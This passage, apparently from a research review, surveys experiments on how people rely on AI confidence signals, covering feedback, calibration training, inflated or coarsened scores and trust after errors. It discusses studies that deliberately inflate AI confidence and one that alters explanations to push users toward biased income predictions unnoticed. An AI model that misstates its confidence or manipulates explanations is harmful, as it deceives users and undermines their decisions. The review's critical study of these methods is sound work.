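The gap between the first two rows grew from about 8 points to 35, so people became more selective rather than just trusting the chatbot less. Feedback can't have taught them to predict which answers would be wrong, because the chatbot's errors were random. They must have worked out more of the puzzles themselves, and their higher score on the puzzle they did alone supports this.

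Even so, Shaw and Nave's motivated participants gained nothing overall from the chatbot, scoring 63% with it and 64% without. The help from right answers roughly cancelled the harm from wrong ones. Participants who were neither paid nor given feedback gained about seven percentage points. A chatbot that is right half the time therefore helps people more if they would otherwise not think hard, though a better chatbot could help both groups.

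The design combined payment with feedback, so its results don't show which mattered. In the film experiments, payment without feedback raised the share of right answers by only about five to seven percentage points when the AI was available. The payments there were smaller, and few people could work out a detail they had forgotten, such as the colour of a turtle. Incentives probably help most when users can check the AI's answers themselves.

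### Knowing one's own accuracy

To compare the system's chance of being right with their own, users need to know both. Among the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o, overconfidence in their own evidence did more damage than misjudging the AI, so teaching people how likely they are to be right looks promising.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to calibrate people's confidence in their own predictions of incomes. These were having people consider why they might be wrong, having them treat the prediction as a bet, and showing them how their confidence compared with their results. When people worked without an AI, considering why they might be wrong and seeing their results both brought confidence closer to accuracy, though people found the first tiring and liked it less. When an AI then gave advice, participants with calibrated self-confidence rejected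 good advice less often and performed better, but they accepted bad advice as often as before.

That asymmetry makes sense because an overconfident person who learns that she is often wrong has a reason to rely on the system more, but doing so doesn't help her spot its mistakes. The improvement may also depend on the system being accurate enough to rely on.

A less encouraging follow-up, *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), gave 128 people 20 income predictions with feedback on both their answers and their confidence. It classed 90.6% of them as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident. Another 159 people did the same exercise, received a summary of how well calibrated they were, and then made 20 more predictions. Those who continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated, although the task was the same and they had just seen the feedback.

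People who got AI help became more accurate. When they made their own prediction first and then saw the AI's, their confidence was also better calibrated than that of people without AI. But Cau and Spano traced this to people moving both their predictions and their confidence towards the AI's, without judging its advice critically. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's confidence stayed closer to an AI's even after the AI was removed.

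A user who adopts the system's confidence as her own appears to know how reliable her own judgment is, as long as the system is well calibrated. If the system is overconfident, she will be too. She also can no longer compare her own confidence with the system's to decide whether to rely on it. If she is 80% confident only because the system is, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

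### Lessons about AI

Schools and employers can teach people how AI systems work and fail. But these lessons, like a general warning, may lower people's trust in correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly chose some high-school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't reduce this. It did make students ignore right recommendations more often, so it lowered only the useful part of their reliance.

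Practice in judging particular exchanges may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, held a two-hour workshop at a French middle school in which pupils predicted whether a chatbot would respond satisfactorily to a prompt, examined the response and revised the prompt. Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

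| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their own final answers were modestly better. The drop in acceptance was clear only for incomplete prompts, but a direct test of whether the drop was larger for incomplete than for complete prompts was inconclusive. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomizing individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Whether pupils accept a prompt is also only indirect evidence of whether they would accept an answer.

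An experiment in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measured students' answers directly. Students who had to reflect while using ChatGPT accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students who used it freely. Both groups usually accepted correct ones. The explanatory text did not have this selective effect. However, the procedure required students to reflect, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would keep doing so on their own.

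Knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee good judgement while using it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a trial in which AI-literacy training did not eliminate excessive deference to a language model in medical diagnosis, though it may have reduced it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that confident people are more likely to learn about AI.

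### What carries over to another system

A correction learned with one confidence signal can fail with another. Suppose a user of Li and Steyvers' overconfident system learns to accept only answers marked 70% or higher. If she applies this rule consistently, she judges about 94% of the answers correctly. With the underconfident system, the same rule still rejects every wrong answer but also rejects nearly nine in ten of the right ones. Her score falls to about 55%, below the 62% that newcomers scored in their first ten rounds with that signal. The 94% and 55% figures are calculated from the published distributions, because nobody in the experiment changed systems. A practised user might relearn faster than a novice learns, but she would need to see outcomes again or be told that the scale had changed.

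People do bring some habits to new situations, whether or not those habits fit. Participants in Li and Steyvers' task expected a higher number to mean a better answer. That expectation suits most signals, but it kept many of those given a reversed signal from using it correctly. Colombatto and Fleming's participants interpreted machines' speed in a way that makes sense for people.

Checking an answer against the question should carry over better, because it doesn't depend on any confidence scale. The French workshop is the most direct evidence, since its exercises covered different subjects from the science problems two days later. But it showed transfer only between tasks, over a short time and with similar chatbots, which is little evidence about a new system a year later. Checking also works only when the user has something to check against, as with a puzzle but not a half-remembered film.

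Self-knowledge should transfer between AIs better than any other skill, because a user's own accuracy on a task doesn't change when she switches to another AI. So far, the evidence that it can be taught is weak. In Cau and Spano's experiment, it didn't carry over from one set of 20 predictions to the next when users had no AI to help them.

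## Experiments that change both sides

An experiment must vary both the signal and the user to show whether improving one makes up for not improving the other. It needs at least four groups, like the four cells in the worked examples, so that both untrained and trained users are tested with an old and a new signal. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closest to this design in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave people an AI with accurate or inaccurate confidence scores, first without and then with help in judging the scores.

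### A warning about the AI's confidence

In two experiments with 126 people each, participants looked at photographs and said whether they showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The groups differed only in the AI's stated confidence, which averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average.

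Everyone did ten practice tasks, filled in a trust survey, and then did 30 test tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, the practice tasks had no feedback either. In the second, participants began by reading that their AI was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated, with an explanation and an example. After each practice task they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

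| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Recognised the miscalibration | Right advice not adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 83% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | – | 73% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 73% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 80% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | – | 73% | 29% | 12.5 points |
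| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 80% | 32% | 8.0 points |

(The gain is from first to final answers. The share of right advice not adopted is so high because it appears to include tasks on which the first answer was already right.)

Without help, an error of ten points in the AI's average confidence score reduced the benefit people got from the AI by about 40%. An overconfident AI led people to adopt more wrong advice but no more right advice, while an underconfident AI led them to adopt less right advice and about as much wrong advice. This would happen if people kept the same confidence cut-off for accepting advice and right answers tended to have higher scores. Raising every score would then move wrong answers above the cut-off, and lowering every score would move right answers below it. Most participants with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right.

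With help, about three quarters noticed the problem, but their results hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI adopted less wrong advice than before and also less right advice. For overconfidence, the test for complements gives

$$I = (12.5 - 8.0) - (11.9 - 7.2) = -0.2$$

and for underconfidence the result is also close to zero. Calibration was worth about five points with or without the help, and the help was worth less than one point with any of the signals.

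These estimates are rough. With 42 people per group, the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of nearly five points either way on $I$. Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to get the help. Participants in the second experiment had slightly less favourable attitudes to AI before starting (an average of 3.4 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). The comparison of signals within the second experiment is sounder because the researchers randomly assigned people to the signals. It shows that people warned about a miscalibrated AI still gained clearly less than people with a calibrated one.

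### Knowing that a signal is wrong without knowing how to correct it

This result is consistent with the worked example, where either repair was enough because the user knew how accurate the AI was at each confidence score. A user who knows that an overconfident AI's scores are ten points too high can subtract ten and have the calibrated signal. These participants had learned only that the scores were too high or too low.

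The example in the warning may even have misled them about the size of the error. It described an overconfident AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap averaged ten. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a typical score of 80% would get 60%, which is lower than people's own 65%, and would have reason to reject the advice. Someone who subtracted ten would get 70% and have reason to follow it. This can't be the whole explanation, though. The example for the underconfident AI also exaggerated the gap, which should have encouraged people to follow its advice, but they adopted little more of it than people without the warning.

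Ten practice tasks were also too few for participants to work out the correction themselves. Even with perfect records, a user would need about 120 outcomes to tell 80% accuracy from 70% accuracy with a 10% risk of mistaking either for the other. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct an overconfident signal in 50 rounds, but that signal separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

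The survey results point to another obstacle to recoding a score, which requires a user to recognise that the number is wrong without trusting the answer less. People who had been warned about an overconfident AI trusted its scores less than people who had not (4.2 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), which was reasonable. But they also trusted its predictions less (4.4 against 5.2), although the predictions were just as accurate and they had seen the AI's accuracy in practice. Trust in predictions also fell with the underconfident AI, from 5.0 to 4.4, but barely changed with the calibrated AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

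The warning therefore mostly lowered trust in general, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that an effective intervention has to do more. A more useful warning might state the actual accuracy, for example "answers marked 80% have been right 70% of the time". But a developer who has that data could correct the display instead. Such a warning makes most sense when whoever gives it can't change the display, such as a hospital that bought its system from another company.

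### Stated confidence against a track record

Users also judge a confidence score by what they know of the system's past accuracy. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) randomly assigned participants to models with higher or lower confidence, higher or lower stated accuracy on earlier data, and higher or lower accuracy during the experiment. Each participant made 40 predictions about whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each one, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and its confidence, made a final choice, and rated how likely the model was to be right.

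Confidence affected what people believed about the model's predictions, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed those predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. Both kinds of accuracy affected all three. Once people had seen the model make predictions, its observed accuracy usually had the largest effect, except on belief. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* summarizes this study but doesn't mention the effect on belief.

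But the differences in behaviour were small. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis, confidence accounts for about 11% of the variation in belief and none of the variation in self-reported trust, while stated accuracy accounts for about 2% and 3.5% respectively. Each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction. So the experiment is good evidence that a signal can change a belief without changing the decision, and weaker evidence that a track record changes decisions much more than a confidence signal does.

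Rechkemmer and Yin think it may be irrational to rely so heavily on observed accuracy, since people saw only a small number of cases. A model that is right 70% of the time will score below 60% or above 80% in about one in five sets of 20 predictions. A user who ignores a good confidence signal because of an unlucky start is relying on a rough average instead of information about each case.

### After a run of confident errors

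A user's history with a system can also affect how she later reads an accurate signal. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, one at a time, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then saw the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

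In normal rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. One group saw only normal rounds. A second group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more normal rounds. After the five wrong answers, the second group won an average of 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the first group. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence instead of the five wrong ones. It won 4.2 cents per question, but its bets fell less than the second group's.

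In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors seen | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings per question from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
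| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

The figures don't fall steadily from row to row, so small differences between them mean little. But after 25 normal rounds, people who had seen five errors were still betting about a fifth less, even though they could read the confidence signal well again. They judged 90% of the answers correctly, close to the best possible score in normal rounds of about 91%, which comes from accepting only answers marked 45% or higher.

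Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the lower bets as damage to the collaboration, and they did cost participants money in this game. When judgements are right nine times in ten, a player who cares only about average winnings should always bet the full ten cents. But nobody had told the participants that the run of errors had ended. A user who has seen a system fail five times in a row with high confidence has reason to think it could happen again, so some caution is sensible until she knows what went wrong. A developer who repairs such a fault could therefore gain by also explaining the repair.

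Distrust also spread between topics. When the confident errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users lowered their bets more where the errors had occurred, but the drop was more than half as large on the topic where the signal had stayed accurate. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" here means recovery over dozens of questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the effect might be weaker for people who use a system in short sessions with long breaks between them.

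### Better answers with errors in new places

In the betting game, the system got worse for a while and users remembered it. An improvement can also cause trouble, as recalibration did for the user with the 95% rule. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested a similar case with users who had learned from experience where an AI made mistakes. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Some groups got a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of errors, while others got an incompatible one, which fixed old errors but added new ones.

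The compatible update improved the joint performance of people and AI, while the incompatible one made it worse, although both updates were equally accurate. In an invented example, the old AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and the user has learned to recognise those cases and answer them correctly herself, so together they get all 100 right. If the new AI is wrong in 15 of the same 20 cases, she still gets all 100 right and only wastes effort overruling five answers that are now correct. If the new AI is instead wrong in five of the old cases and ten new ones, she follows it in the ten new cases and the joint score falls to 90.

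Performance in the experiment rose as people learned, levelled off, dropped after the update and then levelled off again as they adjusted. The loss from a single update is therefore partly temporary, but frequent updates may leave users little time to adjust before the next one. The paper also found that training a model on more data can make it more accurate while leaving compatibility surprisingly low. It proposes a training objective that lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

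This is only indirect evidence that recalibration can do harm, because the update changed which answers were wrong as well as the confidence scores shown with them.

### Track records of language models

Those three experiments used scripted or simple predictive models that gave short answers. Language models can also argue for their answers, which may give users more to judge the answers by or make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used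 the fifth to test how far people relied on it.

| | Persuaded by a model with a helpful record | Persuaded by a model with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people's trust in the two models did not reliably differ. People couldn't tell from conversation alone that a model had been wrong every time. With feedback, four conversations were enough to produce a large difference in trust. One of the four experiments randomly varied both the model's record and the feedback, and it found the same pattern. A good record and feedback were therefore complements in winning people's trust, since the record had no reliable effect without feedback.

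However, in the first experiment, which had 123 participants after exclusions, people with a helpful model moved their confidence an average of 46 points towards its answer even when that answer was false, about as far as they moved overall. They had learned to trust the source but could not tell when it was wrong. In Li and Steyvers' model, feedback changed their baseline trust, but they could not become more sensitive to stated confidence because none was given.

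The model's arguments also seem to have added little to this learning. A helpful record did not increase the influence of conversations significantly more than it increased the influence of hints that gave only the model's answer. Still, Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than hints overall, and participants relied on language models more than on other people (83% versus 65%). Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so people don't need to see a run of good answers before they trust a language model.

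Ordinary users describe more mixed reactions to errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that false answers from language models had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had not known that models invent facts and probably lost trust when they saw an example in the survey. Others said their trust depended on what was at stake. These are self-reported attitudes, so they don't show whether the people whose trust was unchanged checked more answers afterwards.

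### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments randomly varies both the accuracy of stated confidence and the user's training while giving users enough practice for the training to work. Li and colleagues used suitable confidence signals but added the help in a separate experiment, with ten practice tasks. Jones and colleagues randomised both the system's record and the feedback but showed no confidence scores. Everyone in the betting game got feedback, so that experiment can't show the effect of feedback.

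A direct test would randomly assign each person to a calibrated or an overconfident signal and, separately, to one of four kinds of preparation: none, a warning that gives only the direction of the error, a table showing how often answers are right at each confidence level, or long practice with feedback. If the theory is right, the table would raise scores with the overconfident signal and add nothing with the calibrated one, while the warning would help little with either. Adding a third signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones would test the opposite prediction, that training and a more informative signal make each other more useful.

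Such a study would have to be fairly large. If scores varied as much as in the city photograph task, and the table fully made up for the overconfidence, the researchers would need about 84 people per group, twice as many as Li and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. For an effect half that size, they would need about 340 per group. If the error were only ten points, practice would have to include well over a hundred tasks, unless the signal separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well.

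The same study could also measure how much recalibrating an overconfident system harms users who have already learned to correct for its overconfidence. After practice, the researchers would recalibrate the system for all of these users but tell only half of them. The uninformed half's drop in performance, and the number of tasks they needed to recover, would measure the harm. Comparing them with the informed half would show how much of that harm a notice prevents.

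## Experiments that fit the signal to the way users read it

Teaching people to read a confidence signal takes many examples with feedback, and warning them that the signal was inaccurate had almost no effect in the city photograph task. A designer can instead change the signal to fit the way users already read it. If people give an accurate number too little weight, a larger number or a simpler message may lead them to the decision the accurate number should have produced.

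### Inflating the AI's confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) ran the experiment with distorted numbers that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tried to explain. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments or people's incomes. They placed a pointer on a scale between the two answers, saw the AI's advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move their pointer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

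The researchers first recorded how 246 people responded to the undistorted advice. People changed their response only about half the time, so the researchers modelled them in two stages:

1. The first stage predicts whether a person will change her response at all.
2. The second predicts how far she will move if she does.

Each stage is a small neural network. Its inputs include the person's confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the person and the advice agree, and personal details such as age and education.

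The researchers then looked for the distortion that would give the best final answers according to this model. If $A$ is the log-odds of the AI's probability, the user sees

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ stretches the differences between confidence levels, and $\beta$ raises the confidence of every answer. The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same. Setting $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0 leaves the confidence levels unchanged.

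If both parameters are set to 1 for illustration, an answer with 60% confidence has log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding 1 gives 1.41, which converts back to 80%. Similarly, 90% becomes 96% and 51% becomes 74%. The order of the numbers never changes, so the adjustment deliberately introduces monotone miscalibration. The fitted function had a large $\beta$, which suggests that people tend to ignore weakly stated advice.

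The researchers tested the fitted function on about 50 new American participants per task, randomly giving each person either the original or the inflated advice. Inflation improved final accuracy on nearly all four tasks. Among British participants, the improvement was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The American gains were also larger on these two tasks, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than on the other two, where it was right 78% of the time.

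A possible explanation for that pattern is that people working alone were right only 64% to 73% of the time, less often than the AI, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to help. A smaller experiment on paintings supports this. One version showed the same very high confidence for every answer, so people could not use it to tell which answers were doubtful. After adjustment for people's first responses, accuracy rose by 29 points with this version, 28.5 with the fitted function and 19 with the original advice, though each version had only about 25 participants. The experiments are therefore good evidence that inflated confidence makes people rely more on a better adviser, but weak evidence that it helps them tell good advice from bad. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same inflation would probably do harm.

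Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead the user. They call the methods "not currently suitable for practical use" and say they aimed to show why designers should model the people who use an AI. Later they argue that the approach could be deployed with an accurate enough model of the user. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) instead favours multicalibration to the user's own confidence, which keeps the confidence numbers accurate.

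### How less information can produce better decisions

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replace the signal's exact numbers with a few wide categories, without stating anything false. They choose the boundaries so that people act on the categories correctly.

Suppose an AI gives loan applicants a 95%, 60%, 40% or 5% chance of repaying, with equal numbers of applicants at each level, and that these figures are accurate. The loan officer has read the same files as the AI, so her own estimates add no information. At every level, she estimates a 30% chance for half the applicants and 70% for the other half. She still averages her estimate with the AI's and approves anyone whose average is above 50%.

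With exact numbers, she approves all the 95% applicants and refuses all the 5% ones. But her average for an applicant marked 60% who made a poor impression is 45%, so she refuses him, and her average for one marked 40% who made a good impression is 55%, so she approves him. If she sees only "above 50%" or "below 50%", she approves everyone in the upper category, because they repay 77.5% of the time on average and even a poor impression lowers her estimate only to about 54%. She refuses everyone in the lower category, where the average repayment rate is 22.5%.

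| AI's number | Right decisions, exact numbers | Two categories, split at 50% | Two categories, split at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| All | 72.5% | 77.5% | 61.3% |

When marginal cases are grouped with strong ones, she follows the signal for both instead of judging the marginal ones by her impression. The boundary matters because "below 70%", in the last column, covers everyone from 5% to 60% and averages 35%, which is too weak a warning to override a good impression.

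Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a person misreads exact numbers, and the designer knows that person's own impression of the case, some pair of categories always works better than the exact numbers. A designer usually doesn't know the person's impression. The best boundary between the categories is then close to the point at which someone would approve based on the AI's number alone, which is 50% when both kinds of error are equally bad. This approximation holds only if small shifts in the boundary change few people's willingness to follow the message, and if the people who follow it have seen fairly typical cases.

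### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real applications with known outcomes to the lender Home Credit, and earned ten cents for each correct decision. The AI was trained on Home Credit's records and used all the information the specialists saw. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. The researchers explained how accurate the AI was and where the boundary lay.

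| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| AI's exact percentage | 69.8% |
| Whether the AI's score was above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The two categories split at 50% beat the exact percentage by four points, with a margin of error of about three points. Comparing decisions on the same applications reduces the advantage to 2.9 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss had predicted in advance, in their analysis plan, that the 50% boundary would do best. The trial's public registration, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024), had also stated that coarsening would help "at the right thresholds".

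Like the officer in the example, the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. The two-category signal mainly helped them approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused, especially when they were unsure. It also saved them about three seconds per application compared with the exact percentage.

But someone who always followed the AI's score would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists scored lower than that with exact percentages, and the best signal closed only about a third of the gap. Coarsening the signal is therefore most useful where a person has to make the final decision, as in mortgage lending, where lenders keep people involved partly because of legal liability.

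### When the user knows something the AI does not

Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar signal on their fact-checkers and found no benefit. They grouped the AI's predictions into three ranges and showed each prediction as the average of its range: 24%, 57% or 81%. The fact-checkers were right 72.5% of the time with the three levels and 72.3% with exact numbers.

The two experiments differ in what users could contribute. The loan specialists had no relevant information that the AI lacked, so any signal that made them follow it more closely was an improvement. The fact-checkers, who could search the web, did better than the AI where its confidence was low. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if the only aim had been agreement with the AI, the best signal for the fact-checkers would also have been two categories, split at about 52%. People in the two experiments may therefore have responded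 to categories similarly, even though following the AI was the right policy in only one of them.

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives the general rule that coarsening can achieve the best possible outcome for a biased reader only if the categories are both safe and lossless. Categories are safe if the reader takes the right action despite the bias, and lossless if merging the cases loses nothing of value. The split at 50% meets both conditions for the officer who has read only the file, because she should approve everyone above it and refuse everyone below.

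A second officer also interviews each applicant. Suppose a good interview is twice as likely with someone who will repay as with someone who won't, a bad one is half as likely, and she weighs this evidence correctly. With exact numbers, she refuses applicants marked 60% who interview badly, approves those marked 40% who interview well, and gets 80.8% of her decisions right. With two categories, she can't tell a 60% applicant from a 95% one, so she approves both even after a bad interview, and her accuracy is 77.5%. The categories therefore lower her accuracy by more than three points, although they raised the first officer's by five.

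Braghieri also shows that biased reading is hardest to correct in the decisions where an unbiased reader would gain most from the information. So a designer can expect coarsening to work least well where good decisions depend most on the signal.

### Whether altering the signal is honest

The case for fitting the signal is mainly practical, since it works from the first use and doesn't require people to change their habits. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that training people to reason about probabilities achieves little unless it is extensive, and that the benefits rarely carry over to other subjects. Designers also already simplify confidence. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of published guidance, includes advice to translate confidence values into concepts people already understand, and to consider categories when confidence has to be shown directly.

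The most serious objection to inflating confidence is that it deceives users. Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that the altered number can serve as a nudge, since someone who sees 70% may not take in what it implies. This defence works at best for the decision the designer had in mind. Suppose the tenant's chatbot shows 80% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The inflated figure may stop her replacing the answer with a worse guess of her own. But she also uses it to decide whether to call the court, and it makes the chance of error look like 20% instead of 40%, so she thinks the call justifies only half as much trouble.

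A model of how people respond can also be used against them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained such models on people's responses to explanations that showed how much each fact had contributed to an AI's prediction. They then altered the explanations but not the predictions. When the changes were meant to help, people made better decisions on most of the four tasks. When the changes were designed to push people towards biased predictions, such as high incomes for men and low incomes for women, their decisions became less fair. People generally noticed nothing wrong in either case. The method is the same as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, except that this study altered explanations rather than confidence scores.

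Coarsening a score keeps it accurate, because an applicant marked "above 50%" does have a score above 50%. But it withholds information, and whoever sets the boundaries decides what to withhold. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that shares the losses from wrong decisions with a user who can pay for a closer review. The provider does best by setting categories according to when it wants the user to start a review, and may merge cases that call for opposite decisions. Each message would be accurate, but the categories would reflect the provider's costs as well as the user's.

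A language model can also learn to suit its readers without overstating its confidence. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model with a simulated listener, rewarding wording that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Human readers then accepted 47% fewer wrong answers to trivia questions and as many right ones as before. The training widened the difference in expressed confidence between right and wrong answers instead of raising confidence in all of them, so it avoids the deception and loss of detail that inflation causes.

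### Readers who need no correction

Altering a signal for the average user can harm someone who already reads it well. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, no answer shows less than 73% confidence, so a reader who takes the number literally and is right 65% of the time on their own will follow every answer, including those barely more likely to be right than wrong. Coarsening the signal can cause the same problem to a lesser degree, as the officer with the interviews found.

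One option is to let people choose their signal. At the end of the loan experiment, 69 of the 149 specialists chose the exact percentage, 45 chose two categories and 35 chose no AI. Their choices often didn't match what had worked for them. Of those who had scored highest with a two-category signal, only 31% chose that kind of signal and half chose the exact percentage. But with ten cases per condition, chance could easily have determined which signal appeared to suit someone best.

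The designer could instead choose the boundary for each user. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which boundary would suit that person. Under their model, 30% of the specialists would move to the 70% boundary, 15% would move to the 30% boundary, and the rest would stay at 50%. The model predicts a further gain of 2.5 points, which they had not yet tested in a new experiment. The fact-checking data are less promising. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants by comprehension, performance, effort and overconfidence, and found that a separate policy for each group would raise predicted accuracy by at most half a point.

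In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose leaving the AI's display unchanged and adjusting each person's self-confidence, so that the person relies on the AI more or less as needed. From experiments with 121 people, they estimate that this could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50% at most. The models meant to identify who needs the adjustment were only 67% accurate at predicting self-confidence.

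### What happens when users learn the new scale

Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that users would not change, and gave them no feedback on individual questions. Li and Steyvers found that users who see outcomes can learn to correct for an overconfident signal. That correction removes the benefit of inflating the signal.

Suppose a user would do best to follow answers with more than about a 65% chance of being right, but she distrusts the AI and follows only those she believes have at least an 84% chance. The developer inflates the display with $\beta$ = 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. An answer with a true chance of 66% now shows as 84%, so her cut-off is almost exactly where it should be. Then she notices that answers marked 84% are right only two times in three. She corrects for this and demands 93%, which again corresponds to a true chance of 84%. The developer can restore the gain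 only by inflating further, to $\beta$ = 2 and then $\beta$ = 3:

| | Display for an answer with a 70% chance | Lowest display she follows | True chance at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate signal | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| First inflation | 86% | 84% | 66% |
| She recodes | 86% | 93% | 84% |
| Second inflation | 95% | 93% | 66% |
| She recodes | 95% | 97% | 84% |
| Third inflation | 98% | 97% | 66% |

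Each correction returns her to where she started, but the display gets worse. After the third inflation, every answer with more than about a 91% chance of being right rounds to 100%, so she can no longer tell those answers apart. A newcomer who takes the numbers literally is even worse off, because an answer with a 51% chance of being right now shows as 95%.

The later rounds are a prediction, but the first round agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that exaggerating the signal would help their fact-checkers only until they learned what the numbers meant. A user might also learn from outcomes which answers to follow, and so stop distrusting the AI too much. In that case, she would also have reached the right cut-off with the accurate signal.

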